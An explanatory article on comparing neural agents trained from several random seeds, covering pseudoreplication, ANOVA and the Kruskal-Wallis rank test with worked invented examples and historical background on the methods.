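# Comparing trained neural agents with the Kruskal-Wallis test, Conover-Iman comparisons and Holm-Bonferroni correction

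## Comparing agents trained from several random seeds

The Kruskal-Wallis test, the Conover-Iman comparisons and the Holm-Bonferroni correction are statistical procedures that researchers run in sequence to judge whether several groups of measurements differ by more than chance. Statisticians developed them between 1952 and 1979 for data of any kind. In machine learning, the groups are usually scores from competing designs of a neural agent, a program that uses a neural network to act, for example by playing a game, steering a simulated robot or exchanging signals with a partner. Training involves chance, so a researcher who trains the same design twice gets two agents with different scores. When one design outscores another, the cause may therefore be a better design or a luckier run. The standard tool for separating the two is the analysis of variance (ANOVA), and the three procedures are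 an alternative that uses the order of the scores.

### What a seed changes

A random seed is the number from which a computer generates the random choices of a training run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to experiments on agents that learn from reward, traces the differences between runs to two sources. First, the networks start with different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Second, the agents receive different data, because the environment behaves randomly or because the agents choose different actions. In reinforcement learning, these differences in data compound, since each agent produces its own training data and the quality of those data depends on what it has already learned.

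The seed controls different things in different experiments. For the grid-world agents of Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, the seed fixed the starting weights, the order of the training maps and the random draws behind each action. Rerunning a seed reproduced the final weights bit for bit. For the language models of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed fixed the order of the training text and the starting values of a small set of added weights. Although everything else stayed the same, the variation between training runs was still roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

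Very small differences during training can produce different networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network early in training, changed as little as one weight in the copy, and then trained both with identical randomness. The two ended up as distinct solutions. The same change made later in training had far less effect. This explains why different seeds yield different networks, but it doesn't show whether their scores will differ, because Kwok and colleagues trained their networks long enough to reach similar performance. Sometimes scores do differ widely. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared control programs for a robot arm. One recipe trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with one seed, but in none with another, even when re-tested.

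A design therefore has a score distribution, the spread of final scores it would produce over all possible seeds. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) formally treats an algorithm's performance as a random variable and each run as one draw from it. Patterson and colleagues approximated one such distribution by training 1,000 agents with a single algorithm, DQN, on a simple driving task. The most common score was about −450, a minority of agents scored near −250, and hardly any scored near the mean of −425.

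Almost nobody can do 1,000 runs. With only five, chance alone can make identical algorithms look different. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one unchanged algorithm into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between them. A small number of runs can also make results look more consistent than they are. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, the uncertainty interval on two tasks was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 varied more.

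### The run as the unit of replication

Testing one trained agent for 1,000 episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at the task) does not give 1,000 independent observations of the training method. The mistake is easy to make because testing takes much less computation than training. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, named this error pseudoreplication. In his example, an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves on a lake bed decay at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres, and puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags is legitimate, but it can only show that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert checked 176 experimental studies and found the error in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

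A trained agent corresponds to the spot on the lake bed, and its test episodes to the bags. More episodes tell the researcher more about that one agent, and nothing about what the design would have produced from another seed. If a researcher trains $R$ runs and tests each for $E$ episodes, the uncertainty of the design's average score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{R\,E}$$

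Here $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between runs and $\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}$ the variance between episodes of the same agent. Raising $E$ shrinks only the second part.

In Reveron-Fonseca's measurements, an agent without memory succeeded in about 59% of its episodes, and its true success rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. Testing one such agent for 1,000 episodes and treating them as independent would give a standard error of about 1.6 points, less than a third of the real uncertainty about the design. Reveron-Fonseca estimated that detecting a 5-point gap between this agent and one with memory would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per run, and still 36 with three. Extra evaluations helped more with a cruder measure, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had "acquired" the task. Because that verdict was mostly evaluation noise,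 three evaluations per run halved the seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap, from 93 to 46.

The sensible use of many episodes is to average them into one dependable score per run. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) played 100 Atari games with each of ten trained agents per design, and in some cases all ten seeds gave much the same spread of game scores. A researcher who had sampled only a few games from each would have mistaken ordinary variation between games for a difference between seeds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) likewise recommends summarising each run of a network simulation by a single number and doing the statistics on those numbers, because even a million data packets from one run count as one experimental unit.

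### Testing two agents

This invented example compares three agent designs, each trained from five seeds and scored out of 100. One run of agent B collapsed and finished at 31.

| Agent | Scores of the five runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61, 64, 66, 70, 73 | 66.8 | 22.7 |
| B | 31, 68, 75, 79, 82 | 67.0 | 432.5 |
| C | 77, 84, 86, 88, 90 | 85.0 | 25.0 |

We start with A and C, where C leads by 18.2 points. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption of no difference, which here is that A and C would have equal means over all possible seeds. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The usual test for two means, Student's t-test, divides the difference by its standard error, which for A and C is 3.09 points.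 The ratio is 5.89 and the p-value is about 0.0004. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would conclude that C is better than A.

The gap between B and C is almost as large, at 18.0 points, but B's collapsed run inflates the standard error to 9.57 points. The ratio of the gap to its standard error drops to 1.88 and the p-value rises to about 0.097, so the researcher cannot reject the null hypothesis. This does not show that B and C are equal, because, as Krishnamachari stresses, a large p-value is only an absence of evidence against the null hypothesis.

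Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, or Type I error, and the 0.05 threshold is meant to keep its probability at 5%. A test can also miss a difference that exists. The probability that it detects such a difference is its power, which grows with the size of the difference and the number of runs. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation required close to 20 runs per algorithm, and half a standard deviation required more than 50. Five runs per design, as in the table, can reliably reveal only very large differences. Krishnamachari gives ten seeds as the practical minimum and calls thirty comfortable.

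### One-way ANOVA

ANOVA extends the comparison of means to three or more groups. Its null hypothesis is that all the means are equal. It estimates the variance of the scores in two ways, once from the distances between the group means and once from the scatter inside each group, and checks whether the estimates agree.

Suppose there are $k$ groups and $N$ scores in total, with $n_j$ scores in group $j$. Write $x_{ij}$ for score $i$ of group $j$, $\bar{x}_j$ for that group's mean and $\bar{x}$ for the mean of all the scores. The between-group and within-group mean squares are

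$$MS_{\text{between}} = \frac{\sum_j n_j(\bar{x}_j - \bar{x})^2}{k-1}, \qquad MS_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2}{N-k}$$

and the test statistic is their ratio, $F = MS_{\text{between}} / MS_{\text{within}}$. The denominators $k-1$ and $N-k$ are the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind each estimate. If the null hypothesis is true, both mean squares estimate the same variance and $F$ should lie near 1. Real differences between the means inflate the numerator only.

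For the three agents the mean of all fifteen scores is 72.9, and the calculation runs as follows.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between agents | 1,092.1 | 2 | 546.1 | 3.41 |
| Within agents | 1,920.8 | 12 | 160.1 | |

With 2 and 12 degrees of freedom, $F$ must exceed 3.89 to be significant at the 0.05 level. The observed value of 3.41 gives a p-value of about 0.067. The differences among the three agents are therefore not significant under ANOVA, even though every run of C beat every run of A.

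The run that scored 31 contributes 1,296 of the 1,920.8 in the within-group sum, or 67%, because it lies 36 points below B's mean and the formula squares distances. All five of A's runs together contribute 91. Without the collapsed run, the within-group mean square would fall from 160.1 to 27.3, $F$ would rise to 15.1 and the p-value would drop to about 0.0007.

That calculation diagnoses the run but does not justify deleting it. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers do exclude some poorly performing rats, because scientists have identified genes behind such failures. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge, and users would want to know if a design collapses from one seed in five.

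ANOVA's p-value is exact only under three assumptions. The scores must be independent, which fails if a researcher enters five test sessions of one agent as five runs. The scores in each group must follow a normal distribution, and scores across seeds often do not. The groups must also have equal variances, but B's variance is about 17 times C's and 19 times A's. Five runs per group are too few to show much about the shape of a distribution, but the table offers little support for normality and less for equal variances. Rank tests instead use only the order of the scores, so a collapsed run counts as the lowest score regardless of how far it falls below the others.

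### Why three agents need more than three tests

Even a significant ANOVA would not have shown which agents differed, a limitation of the test noted in Emory University's *Analysis of Variance (One-way ANOVA)*. An alternative is to skip the ANOVA and run a t-test on each pair of agents. For A and C, this gives the p-value of 0.0004 found above, because the test excludes B's erratic scores.

Each additional test is another chance for a false positive. If all three designs were identical, a single test at the 0.05 level would avoid a false positive with probability 0.95, and three independent tests would all avoid one with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore about 14%. It rises to about 26% with four designs (six pairs) and 90% with ten designs (45 pairs).

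These figures are approximate for agents because pairwise tests are not independent, as Colorado State University's *Multiple comparisons* notes. The A–B and A–C comparisons, for instance, both use A's five runs. This overlap changes the exact rate but does not bring it back to 5%.

The researcher first runs the Kruskal-Wallis test, a single (omnibus) test of whether any of the designs differ. If the result is significant, post-hoc Conover-Iman comparisons give a p-value for each pair of designs and so indicate which ones differ. The Holm-Bonferroni correction then increases these p-values to account for the number of pairs, so that the researcher can compare each one with 0.05 and keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%.

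## 1952: Kruskal and Wallis replace scores with ranks

William Kruskal proposed the test in 1951, when he was a newly appointed instructor at the University of Chicago. He then developed it with W. Allen Wallis, the senior colleague who had hired him (Stigler, 2007). Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur (2007) note in *The William Kruskal Legacy* that every major statistics package now includes the test.

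Kruskal and Wallis (1952), in *Use of Ranks in One-Criterion Variance Analysis*, addressed the same problem as ANOVA, which is telling real differences among several groups from chance. They proposed sorting all the observations together, replacing the smallest with 1, the next with 2 and so on, and analysing those ranks. This made the arithmetic easier, which mattered in 1952 (they suggested writing the observations on cards or plastic chips and sorting them). It also removed the assumption of normality and worked for data that consist only of an ordering. They noted that ranking loses information about exact magnitudes.

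### From two groups to several

A rank test for two groups already existed. Frank Wilcoxon published it in 1945, and Henry Mann and D. R. Whitney extended its theory in 1947, so it is now called the Mann-Whitney test or the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. Others found it independently, including J. B. S. Haldane and Cedric Smith, who were studying whether birth order affects a child's chance of showing a hereditary trait.

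Kruskal and Wallis explained the idea with a small example from the statistician E. J. G. Pitman. One group has the values 0, 11, 12 and 20, and the other has 16, 19, 22, 24 and 29. When all nine values are ranked together, the first group holds ranks 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12. If both groups came from the same population, the first group would be equally likely to hold any of the 126 possible sets of four ranks. Four of these sets add up to 12 or less, and by symmetry another four are just as extreme at the high end, so the p-value is 8/126, or about 0.063.

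With three or more groups, a researcher could repeat this for every pair, but false positives would accumulate. Kruskal and Wallis instead ranked the observations from all the groups in one list, giving the joint ranks, and combined the groups' rank sums into a single statistic, H. They believed the general version was new until, while preparing the paper, they learned that T. J. Terpstra and P. G. Rijkoort in the Netherlands were about to publish closely related tests.

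### Deriving H

Keep $k$, $N$ and $n_j$ as in the ANOVA formulas, and write $R_j$ for the sum of group $j$'s joint ranks and $\bar{R}_j = R_j/n_j$ for its mean rank. The numbers from 1 to $N$ average $(N+1)/2$, so if all the scores come from one distribution, every group's mean rank should lie near that value. The natural measure of disagreement is the between-group sum of squares from ANOVA, with ranks in place of scores:

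$$S = \sum_j n_j\left(\bar{R}_j - \frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2$$

To judge whether $S$ is large, we need to know how large chance alone would make it. The variance of the numbers 1 to $N$ is $(N^2-1)/12$. Under the null hypothesis, a group's ranks are a random draw of $n_j$ of those numbers without replacement, and the mean of such a draw has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{R}_j) = \frac{(N+1)(N-n_j)}{12\,n_j}$$

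The factor $N-n_j$ is there because a group that takes up most of the list has little room to vary. A group containing all $N$ scores would have a mean rank of exactly $(N+1)/2$. Multiplying each variance by $n_j$ and adding over the groups gives the average value of $S$ under the null hypothesis, which is $(k-1)\,N(N+1)/12$. Dividing $S$ by $N(N+1)/12$ therefore produces a statistic whose average under the null hypothesis is simply $k-1$, however many runs there are. That statistic is H. Expanding the square turns it into the form that Kruskal and Wallis gave for calculation:

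$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)}\sum_j \frac{R_j^2}{n_j} - 3(N+1)$$

The 12 comes from the variance of consecutive whole numbers, and $3(N+1)$ is the value of the first term when all the mean ranks are equal.

Kruskal and Wallis's first worked example uses invented data for a factory with three bottle-cap machines, one standard and two modified. Only one machine runs on any day, and each observation is one day's output.

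| Machine | Daily output | Ranks | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 340, 345, 330, 342, 338 | 5, 9, 1, 6, 3 | 24 |
| Modification 1 | 339, 333, 344 | 4, 2, 8 | 14 |
| Modification 2 | 347, 343, 349, 355 | 10, 7, 11, 12 | 40 |

With $N = 12$, the formula gives H = 5.656, which has an exact p-value of 0.049. ANOVA on the original outputs gives a p-value of 0.051. The two p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, but the difference between them matters little. The two tests tend to agree when the data contain no extreme values, as is the case here.

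### The same test as ANOVA on ranks

H looks different from the F statistic because it has no within-group term. With ranks, it doesn't need one. The total sum of squares of the numbers 1 to $N$ is always $N(N^2-1)/12$, so once the between-group part is known, the within-group part is whatever remains. If a researcher runs an ordinary one-way ANOVA on the joint ranks and there are no ties, the result is

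$$F_{\text{ranks}} = \frac{H/(k-1)}{(N-1-H)/(N-k)}$$

When H increases, the numerator of F grows and its denominator shrinks, so F increases too. The two statistics therefore put every possible set of ranks in the same order of extremeness. In *A Nonparametric test for the Several Sample Problem*, the mathematical companion to the joint paper, Kruskal (1952) defined the test as one that rejects for large values of the ordinary F ratio computed on ranks.

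### The three agents

The fifteen scores from the running example have the following joint ranks. B's collapsed run, at 31, takes rank 1.

| Agent | Scores | Joint ranks | Rank sum | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61, 64, 66, 70, 73 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 22 | 4.4 |
| B | 31, 68, 75, 79, 82 | 1, 5, 8, 10, 11 | 35 | 7.0 |
| C | 77, 84, 86, 88, 90 | 9, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 63 | 12.6 |

The rank sums add up to 120, as the numbers from 1 to 15 should. Then

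$$H = \frac{12}{15 \times 16}\left(\frac{22^2 + 35^2 + 63^2}{5}\right) - 3 \times 16 = 56.78 - 48 = 8.78$$

Chance alone would give H an average of 2. The usual chi-square approximation turns the observed 8.78 into a p-value of about 0.012, so the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. ANOVA on the scores gave a p-value of 0.067, which was too high to reject it. Replacing the scores with ranks raises the F statistic from 3.41 to 10.09.

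The collapsed run explains the difference. If it had scored 1 instead of 31, or anything else below 61, it would still be the lowest of the fifteen, so every rank would stay the same and H would still be 8.78. With a score of 1, the ANOVA F would fall from 3.41 to 1.96 and the p-value would rise from 0.067 to about 0.18, so a worse failure by B would make the evidence for any difference among the agents look weaker. StatsRef describes a similar case with shipments of goods, in which an extreme value left ANOVA with a p-value of 0.43 while the Kruskal-Wallis p-value was 0.016. Ranks do not always help, since ANOVA is the more sensitive test when its assumptions hold. A researcher should choose between the two before looking at the results, because someone who tries ANOVA, sees 0.067 and then switches to ranks has taken two chances at a false positive.

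Ranking also doesn't correct for pseudoreplication. If a researcher tested each of the fifteen trained agents five times, got the same score for a given agent each time, and entered all 75 scores as separate runs, H would rise from 8.78 to 46.4 and the p-value would fall below one in a billion.

### Tied scores

Ties are common when scores are coarse, such as when each run is scored by its number of successes in ten attempts. Kruskal and Wallis gave tied scores the average of the ranks they occupy. If B's 75 had been a 73, it would have tied with A's best run for ranks 7 and 8, and both would have received a rank of 7.5.

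Averaging leaves the sum of the ranks alone but makes them slightly less spread out, so the variance in the formula for H is a little too large. To compensate, the researcher divides H by

$$1 - \frac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{N^3 - N}$$

where the sum runs over the sets of tied scores and $t$ is the number of scores in each set. For the single tie just described, the divisor is 1 − 6/3,360, or 0.998, and H goes from 8.655 to 8.670. The correction can only raise H.

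The correction for ties usually changes H very little. Kruskal and Wallis applied it to the birth weights of 56 pigs in eight groups. Although 47 of the weights were tied with at least one other, the correction only raised H from 18.464 to 18.566, and they remarked that it was hardly worth the trouble. It matters more when many scores share the same value, as happens when many runs reach the maximum score on an easy task. If every run gets the same score, H and its divisor are both zero and the corrected statistic is undefined.

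### Exact and approximate p-values

Under the null hypothesis, the agents' labels are unrelated to their scores, so every assignment of the joint ranks to the groups is equally likely. The exact p-value is the share of those assignments for which H is at least as large as the observed value. This is a permutation test, an idea that Kruskal and Wallis traced to the statistician R. A. Fisher. A permutation test on raw scores needs a new calculation for every data set, but fifteen untied scores always have ranks 1 to 15, so one table works for every experiment with the same group sizes. The 1952 paper included tables for three groups of up to five scores each.

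With three agents and three seeds each, there are 9!/(3!·3!·3!) = 1,680 arrangements. H is largest when the groups don't overlap at all, with rank sums of 6, 15 and 24:

$$H = \frac{12}{9 \times 10}\left(\frac{6^2 + 15^2 + 24^2}{3}\right) - 3 \times 10 = 7.2$$

Three agents can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways, so six of the 1,680 arrangements reach this value. The exact p-value is 6/1,680, or 0.0036.

The number of arrangements grows quickly. With five seeds each it is already 756,756, which is easy for a computer today but was a serious obstacle in 1952. The chi-square approximation avoids counting them. When the groups are not too small, each mean rank roughly follows a normal distribution, so H, a sum of squared deviations of the mean ranks, roughly follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. There are $k-1$ rather than $k$ because the rank sums add up to a fixed total,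 so the last group's mean rank follows from the others. For three groups, the approximate p-value is $e^{-H/2}$.

At H = 7.2, this formula gives 0.027, more than seven times the exact value. The table below compares the formula's values with the exact values for three agents. The exact values come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for the Kruskal-Wallis Test*.

| Runs per agent | H | Exact p-value | Chi-square p-value |
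|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.57 (largest possible) | 0.067 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 5.60 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 7.20 (largest possible) | 0.0036 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 5.78 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 8.00 | 0.0095 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 8.47 | 0.0099 | 0.015 |

In each row the chi-square p-value is too large. Kruskal and Wallis found the same tendency near the 0.05 and 0.01 levels for groups of up to five. With few seeds, the approximation therefore tends to make a researcher miss real differences and is unlikely to create false ones. For the three agents, the exact p-value must be below 0.0095, because their H of 8.78 exceeds 8.00. The approximate value of 0.012 was slightly too large, but the conclusion is the same.

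With three seeds per agent, the choice between the exact and approximate p-values can decide whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. Rank sums of 6, 17 and 22 give H = 5.96, for which the exact p-value is 0.025 and the approximate one is 0.051. The University of York recommends the approximation for three groups only when each has more than five scores. Many published comparisons of agents use five or fewer seeds, and R's kruskal.test reports only the chi-square approximation. A researcher with three to five seeds per agent should look up the exact value or have a computer count the arrangements. With two seeds for each of three agents, the result cannot be significant at the 0.05 level, since even perfect separation gives an exact p-value of 0.067.

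### What a significant H means

The null hypothesis is that all the score distributions are identical, so rejecting it means that they are not all equal. It does not establish that the means or the medians differ, although people often want to conclude this. Kruskal and Wallis wrote that a significant H shows "that the populations differ, not necessarily that the means differ".

H detects a tendency for the scores in at least one group to be higher or lower than the scores overall. In the running example, a run of C beats a run picked at random from all fifteen about 81% of the time, counting a run compared with itself as half a win. The figure is 43% for B and 26% for A. If the true figure for every design were 50%, collecting more seeds would not make a rejection certain, even if the distributions differed in another way, such as spread.

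This tendency can conflict with the mean because of a single collapsed run. B wins 18 of the 25 pairings between its five runs and A's five, and it would still win 18 if its failed run had scored 1. But B's mean would then be 61.0, well below A's 66.8. Both comparisons are valid, and which matters more depends on how the agents will be used. Someone who can train several agents and keep the best may care little about an occasional collapse, while someone who has to use whatever a single training run produces may care a great deal. H doesn't measure how bad the collapse was, so the researcher should report that separately.

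Reading H as a test of medians requires the further assumption that the distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift up or down. Under that assumption, the medians and means shift by the same amount, so a significant H is evidence of a difference in both. Hart (2001), in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians*, noted that the common description of the two-group test as a comparison of medians is "not strictly true". *Statistics decrypted* (2021), a review of statistical practice in medicine, adds that the two-group test can be significant even when the medians are numerically identical, and requires equal shapes for the Kruskal-Wallis test as well. When the groups have unequal variances, it recommends Welch's ANOVA, which does not assume equal variances, instead of the Kruskal-Wallis test.

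That advice seems too strict if the aim is only to detect some difference between the distributions, because under that null hypothesis the variances are equal by definition. It makes more sense if the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about averages. Kruskal and Wallis examined how inaccurate the test's significance levels could be in that case. They imagined drawing eight observations from each of two populations with the same mean, one so much more variable that its values practically always fall outside the range of the other sample. When those values were equally likely to fall above or below, a result that should occur 1% of the time under the null hypothesis occurred about 7% of the time. When they fell below with probability 0.65, it occurred about 17% of the time. At the 0.05 threshold, the error in the symmetrical case is small, because only the same extreme samples reach significance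 and the rejection rate is still 7%. Kruskal and Wallis found this fairly reassuring, given how extreme the setup was. The lopsided case is more worrying for trained agents, because a design with occasional collapses has a lopsided distribution.

In the running example, B's variance is many times that of A or C, so the assumption of equal shapes is hard to defend. The safe conclusion from H = 8.78 is that the three designs do not all have the same score distribution.

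The test does not establish that C is the best agent, even though C has by far the highest mean rank. H adds the squared deviations of all the groups into one number, which would stay the same if the agents' labels were swapped. C contributes 60% of the total, A 37% and B only 3%, but these shares reflect each agent's distance from the overall average, not from the other agents. With a significant result, C may be better than both others, A may be worse than both, or only A and C may differ. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing each pair, and Dunn (1964), in *Multiple Comparisons Using Rank Sums*, proposed a way to do so using the same joint ranks.

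## From 1954: what ranks gain and lose against ANOVA

Ranking the three agents' scores lowered the p-value from ANOVA's 0.067 to 0.012, but that was one invented data set with a collapsed run. When scores are normally distributed, the distances between them carry information that ranks discard, so a rank test should need more runs than ANOVA to detect the same difference. In 1954 statisticians began to calculate how many more runs it needs.

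### The cost in runs

Relative efficiency is the ratio of the sample sizes two tests need to reach the same power. Breheny's *Relative efficiency* gives an example in which one test needs 100 observations for 80% power and another needs 50, so the second is twice as efficient. The ratio usually depends on the size of the difference and on the desired power. To get a single number, theorists let the samples grow without limit while the difference shrinks at a rate that keeps either test's power from reaching 100%. The limiting ratio is called the asymptotic relative efficiency.

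Andrews (1954), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Some Rank Tests for Analysis of Variance*, derived it for H against F, assuming that the groups' distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift. Mood (1954), in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, gave a value of 3/π, or about 0.955, for the two-group rank test with normal scores. Puri (1964), in *Asymptotic Efficiency of a Class of c-Sample Tests*, showed that the number of groups makes no difference, so the two-group formula also serves for Kruskal-Wallis:

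$$\text{efficiency} = 12\,\sigma^2\left(\int f(x)^2\,dx\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores and $f$ is their probability density. A large variance weakens the F test. The integral is large when many runs have similar scores, which helps the rank test because even a small shift then moves many of one group's scores past the other's.

| Score distribution | Efficiency of Kruskal-Wallis against F | Runs it needs where F needs 20 |
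|---|---|---|
| Parabola-shaped hump (worst case) | 0.864 | 24 |
| Normal | 0.955 | 21 |
| Uniform (all scores in a range equally likely) | 1 | 20 |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails than normal) | 1.5 | 14 |
| Exponential (a long tail on one side) | 3 | 7 |

Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that the efficiency never falls below 0.864 when the distributions differ only by a shift. The rank test therefore needs at most about 16% more runs than ANOVA, while there is no upper limit on how many times more runs ANOVA can need. For the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean or variance, the efficiency is infinite because extra runs do not make the average score more precise.

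The scores of a design that occasionally collapses have none of these shapes. Suppose nine runs in ten score around a typical level with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth around a level five points lower. The formula then gives an efficiency of 2.1, so Kruskal-Wallis needs about 10 runs where F needs 20. But this assumes that the better design raises the scores of successful and collapsed runs by the same amount.

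The advantage reverses if the better design differs only in collapsing less often. Moving 1% of the runs from the collapsed group to the successful one raises the mean by 0.05 points, or 0.0277 of the overall standard deviation of 1.80, but raises the average rank by only 0.0173 of the ranks' standard deviation. Squaring the ratio of these effects, 0.0173/0.0277, gives 0.39, so Kruskal-Wallis needs about 51 runs where F needs 20. Hodges and Lehmann's lower limit doesn't apply because a change in the collapse rate is not a shift. A researcher who expects a new design to collapse less often, but to score no higher when it works, has a good reason to prefer means.

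### A check with groups of seven to ten

Efficiency describes very large samples, but few people train that many agents. In *On Multiple-Comparisons Procedures*, Conover and Iman (1979) compared the two tests on four groups of 7, 8, 9 and 10 simulated scores, with 1,000 simulations per condition. In the "medium" and "strong" conditions, the first two groups were identical and the other two scored higher. The table gives the share of simulations in which each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

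| Scores | Test | No effect | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | F | 0.036 | 0.339 | 0.910 |
| | Kruskal-Wallis | 0.039 | 0.322 | 0.896 |
| Exponential | F | 0.049 | 0.106 | 0.391 |
| | Kruskal-Wallis | 0.055 | 0.119 | 0.423 |
| Lognormal | F | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| | Kruskal-Wallis | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.048 |
| Cauchy | F | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.057 |
| | Kruskal-Wallis | 0.053 | 0.106 | 0.248 |

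With normal scores in the strong condition, the Kruskal-Wallis test rejected the null hypothesis 14 fewer times per 1,000 than the F test, about what the theory would suggest. With Cauchy scores, the F test had almost no power, while Kruskal-Wallis detected the difference about a quarter of the time.

Ranks had only a small advantage on the exponential scores, even though their efficiency for that distribution is 3 in the earlier table. This is because Conover and Iman rescaled the scores instead of shifting them. In the strong condition, they multiplied the scores in the last two groups by 2 and 3, which stretches the distribution as well as raising its mean. The normal and Cauchy groups also differed in spread, so none of these rows is a direct test of the theory for shifts.

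The lognormal row looks wrong. A lognormal score is the exponential of a normal one, and taking exponentials never changes the order of the scores. For Kruskal-Wallis, the strong lognormal condition is therefore the same as normal scores with means of 0, 0, 1 and 2 and equal variances. This is slightly easier than the strong normal condition, where the test rejected 89.6% of the time, so either the row's 4.8% rate or the description of the groups must be wrong. Conover and Iman attributed the low power to unequal variances, but that can't explain it, because a rank test gives the same result before and after the exponential.

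### When no result can be significant

With very few runs, a rank test can fail to reach significance even when every run of one design beats every run of the other. Whelan (2018), in *Some Methods Based on Ranks*, counts the equally likely sets of ranks for the Mann-Whitney test, as in Pitman's example. With $n$ runs per design, the most extreme result, complete separation, can happen in two ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of sets.

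The simplest way to correct for multiple comparisons is to divide 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Holm's correction starts with the same threshold, which it applies to the smallest p-value. With three designs there are three comparisons, so this threshold is 0.0167.

| Runs per design | Possible sets of ranks | Smallest p-value | Most comparisons for which it can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.100 | none |
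| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 | 23 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 | 85 |

With four seeds per design, Mann-Whitney tests on three designs can never pass the first threshold. Five seeds are enough for three or four designs, but a fifth design raises the number of pairs to ten and lowers the threshold to 0.005, which is below the smallest possible p-value of 0.0079. In the running example, every run of C beats every run of A, so their p-value is already at that minimum, and a larger lead would not lower it.

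The t-test has no such limit. For scores of 61, 64 and 66 against 84, 86 and 88, its p-value is about 0.0003, compared with 0.1 for Mann-Whitney. The t-test's p-value is smaller because it assumes that the scores are normal with equal variances, which three runs per design are too few to check. The Conover-Iman comparisons lie between the two tests. They rank the scores from all the designs together and use a t distribution, so Mann-Whitney's minimum does not apply to them.

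### Unequal spread

Unequal variances can make the results of both ANOVA and rank tests misleading, though for different reasons. Textbooks often recommend rank tests for data that violate ANOVA's assumptions, and readers may assume this includes unequal variances.

The F test and the t-test pool the scatter of all the groups into one estimate, which can mislead when the groups differ in both size and variance. Suppose a researcher compares 5 runs of a new design with 20 runs of an old one, and the new design has nine times the variance. If the old design's variance is 1, the pooled estimate is about 2.4, because most of the runs come from the steadier design. The test then uses a standard error of 0.77 for the difference between the means, when the true value is 1.36, so the t statistic is about 1.8 times as large as it should be. If the old design is the more variable one, the standard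 error is too large and the test loses power. Training the same number of seeds for every design avoids most of this error.

Equal numbers of runs do not protect a rank test in the same way. Zimmerman (2004), in *Inflation of Type I Error Rates by Unequal Variances*, drew 50,000 pairs of 25-score samples from each of 25 distributions. The two populations in each pair had equal means but different standard deviations. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 0.05 level when one standard deviation was twice the other.

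| Distribution | t-test | Mann-Whitney |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.052 | 0.058 |
| Scores piled up at a ceiling | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| Exponential | 0.063 | 0.227 |
| Lognormal | 0.074 | 0.393 |

The ceiling row is relevant to agents on an easy task, where many runs reach the maximum score. Errors were large for skewed distributions and small for symmetric ones.

The reason can be worked out for the exponential case. When two exponential distributions have equal means but one is twice as spread out, a score from the narrower one beats a score from the wider one 60% of the time. Most scores in the wider distribution lie well below its mean, which a few very high scores pull up. The Mann-Whitney test detects that 60%. Zimmerman counts each rejection as a false positive because the means are equal, but the difference the test detects is real. Zimmerman also found that the test's rejection rate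 rises with sample size, which happens because more data make a true 60% easier to tell from 50%.

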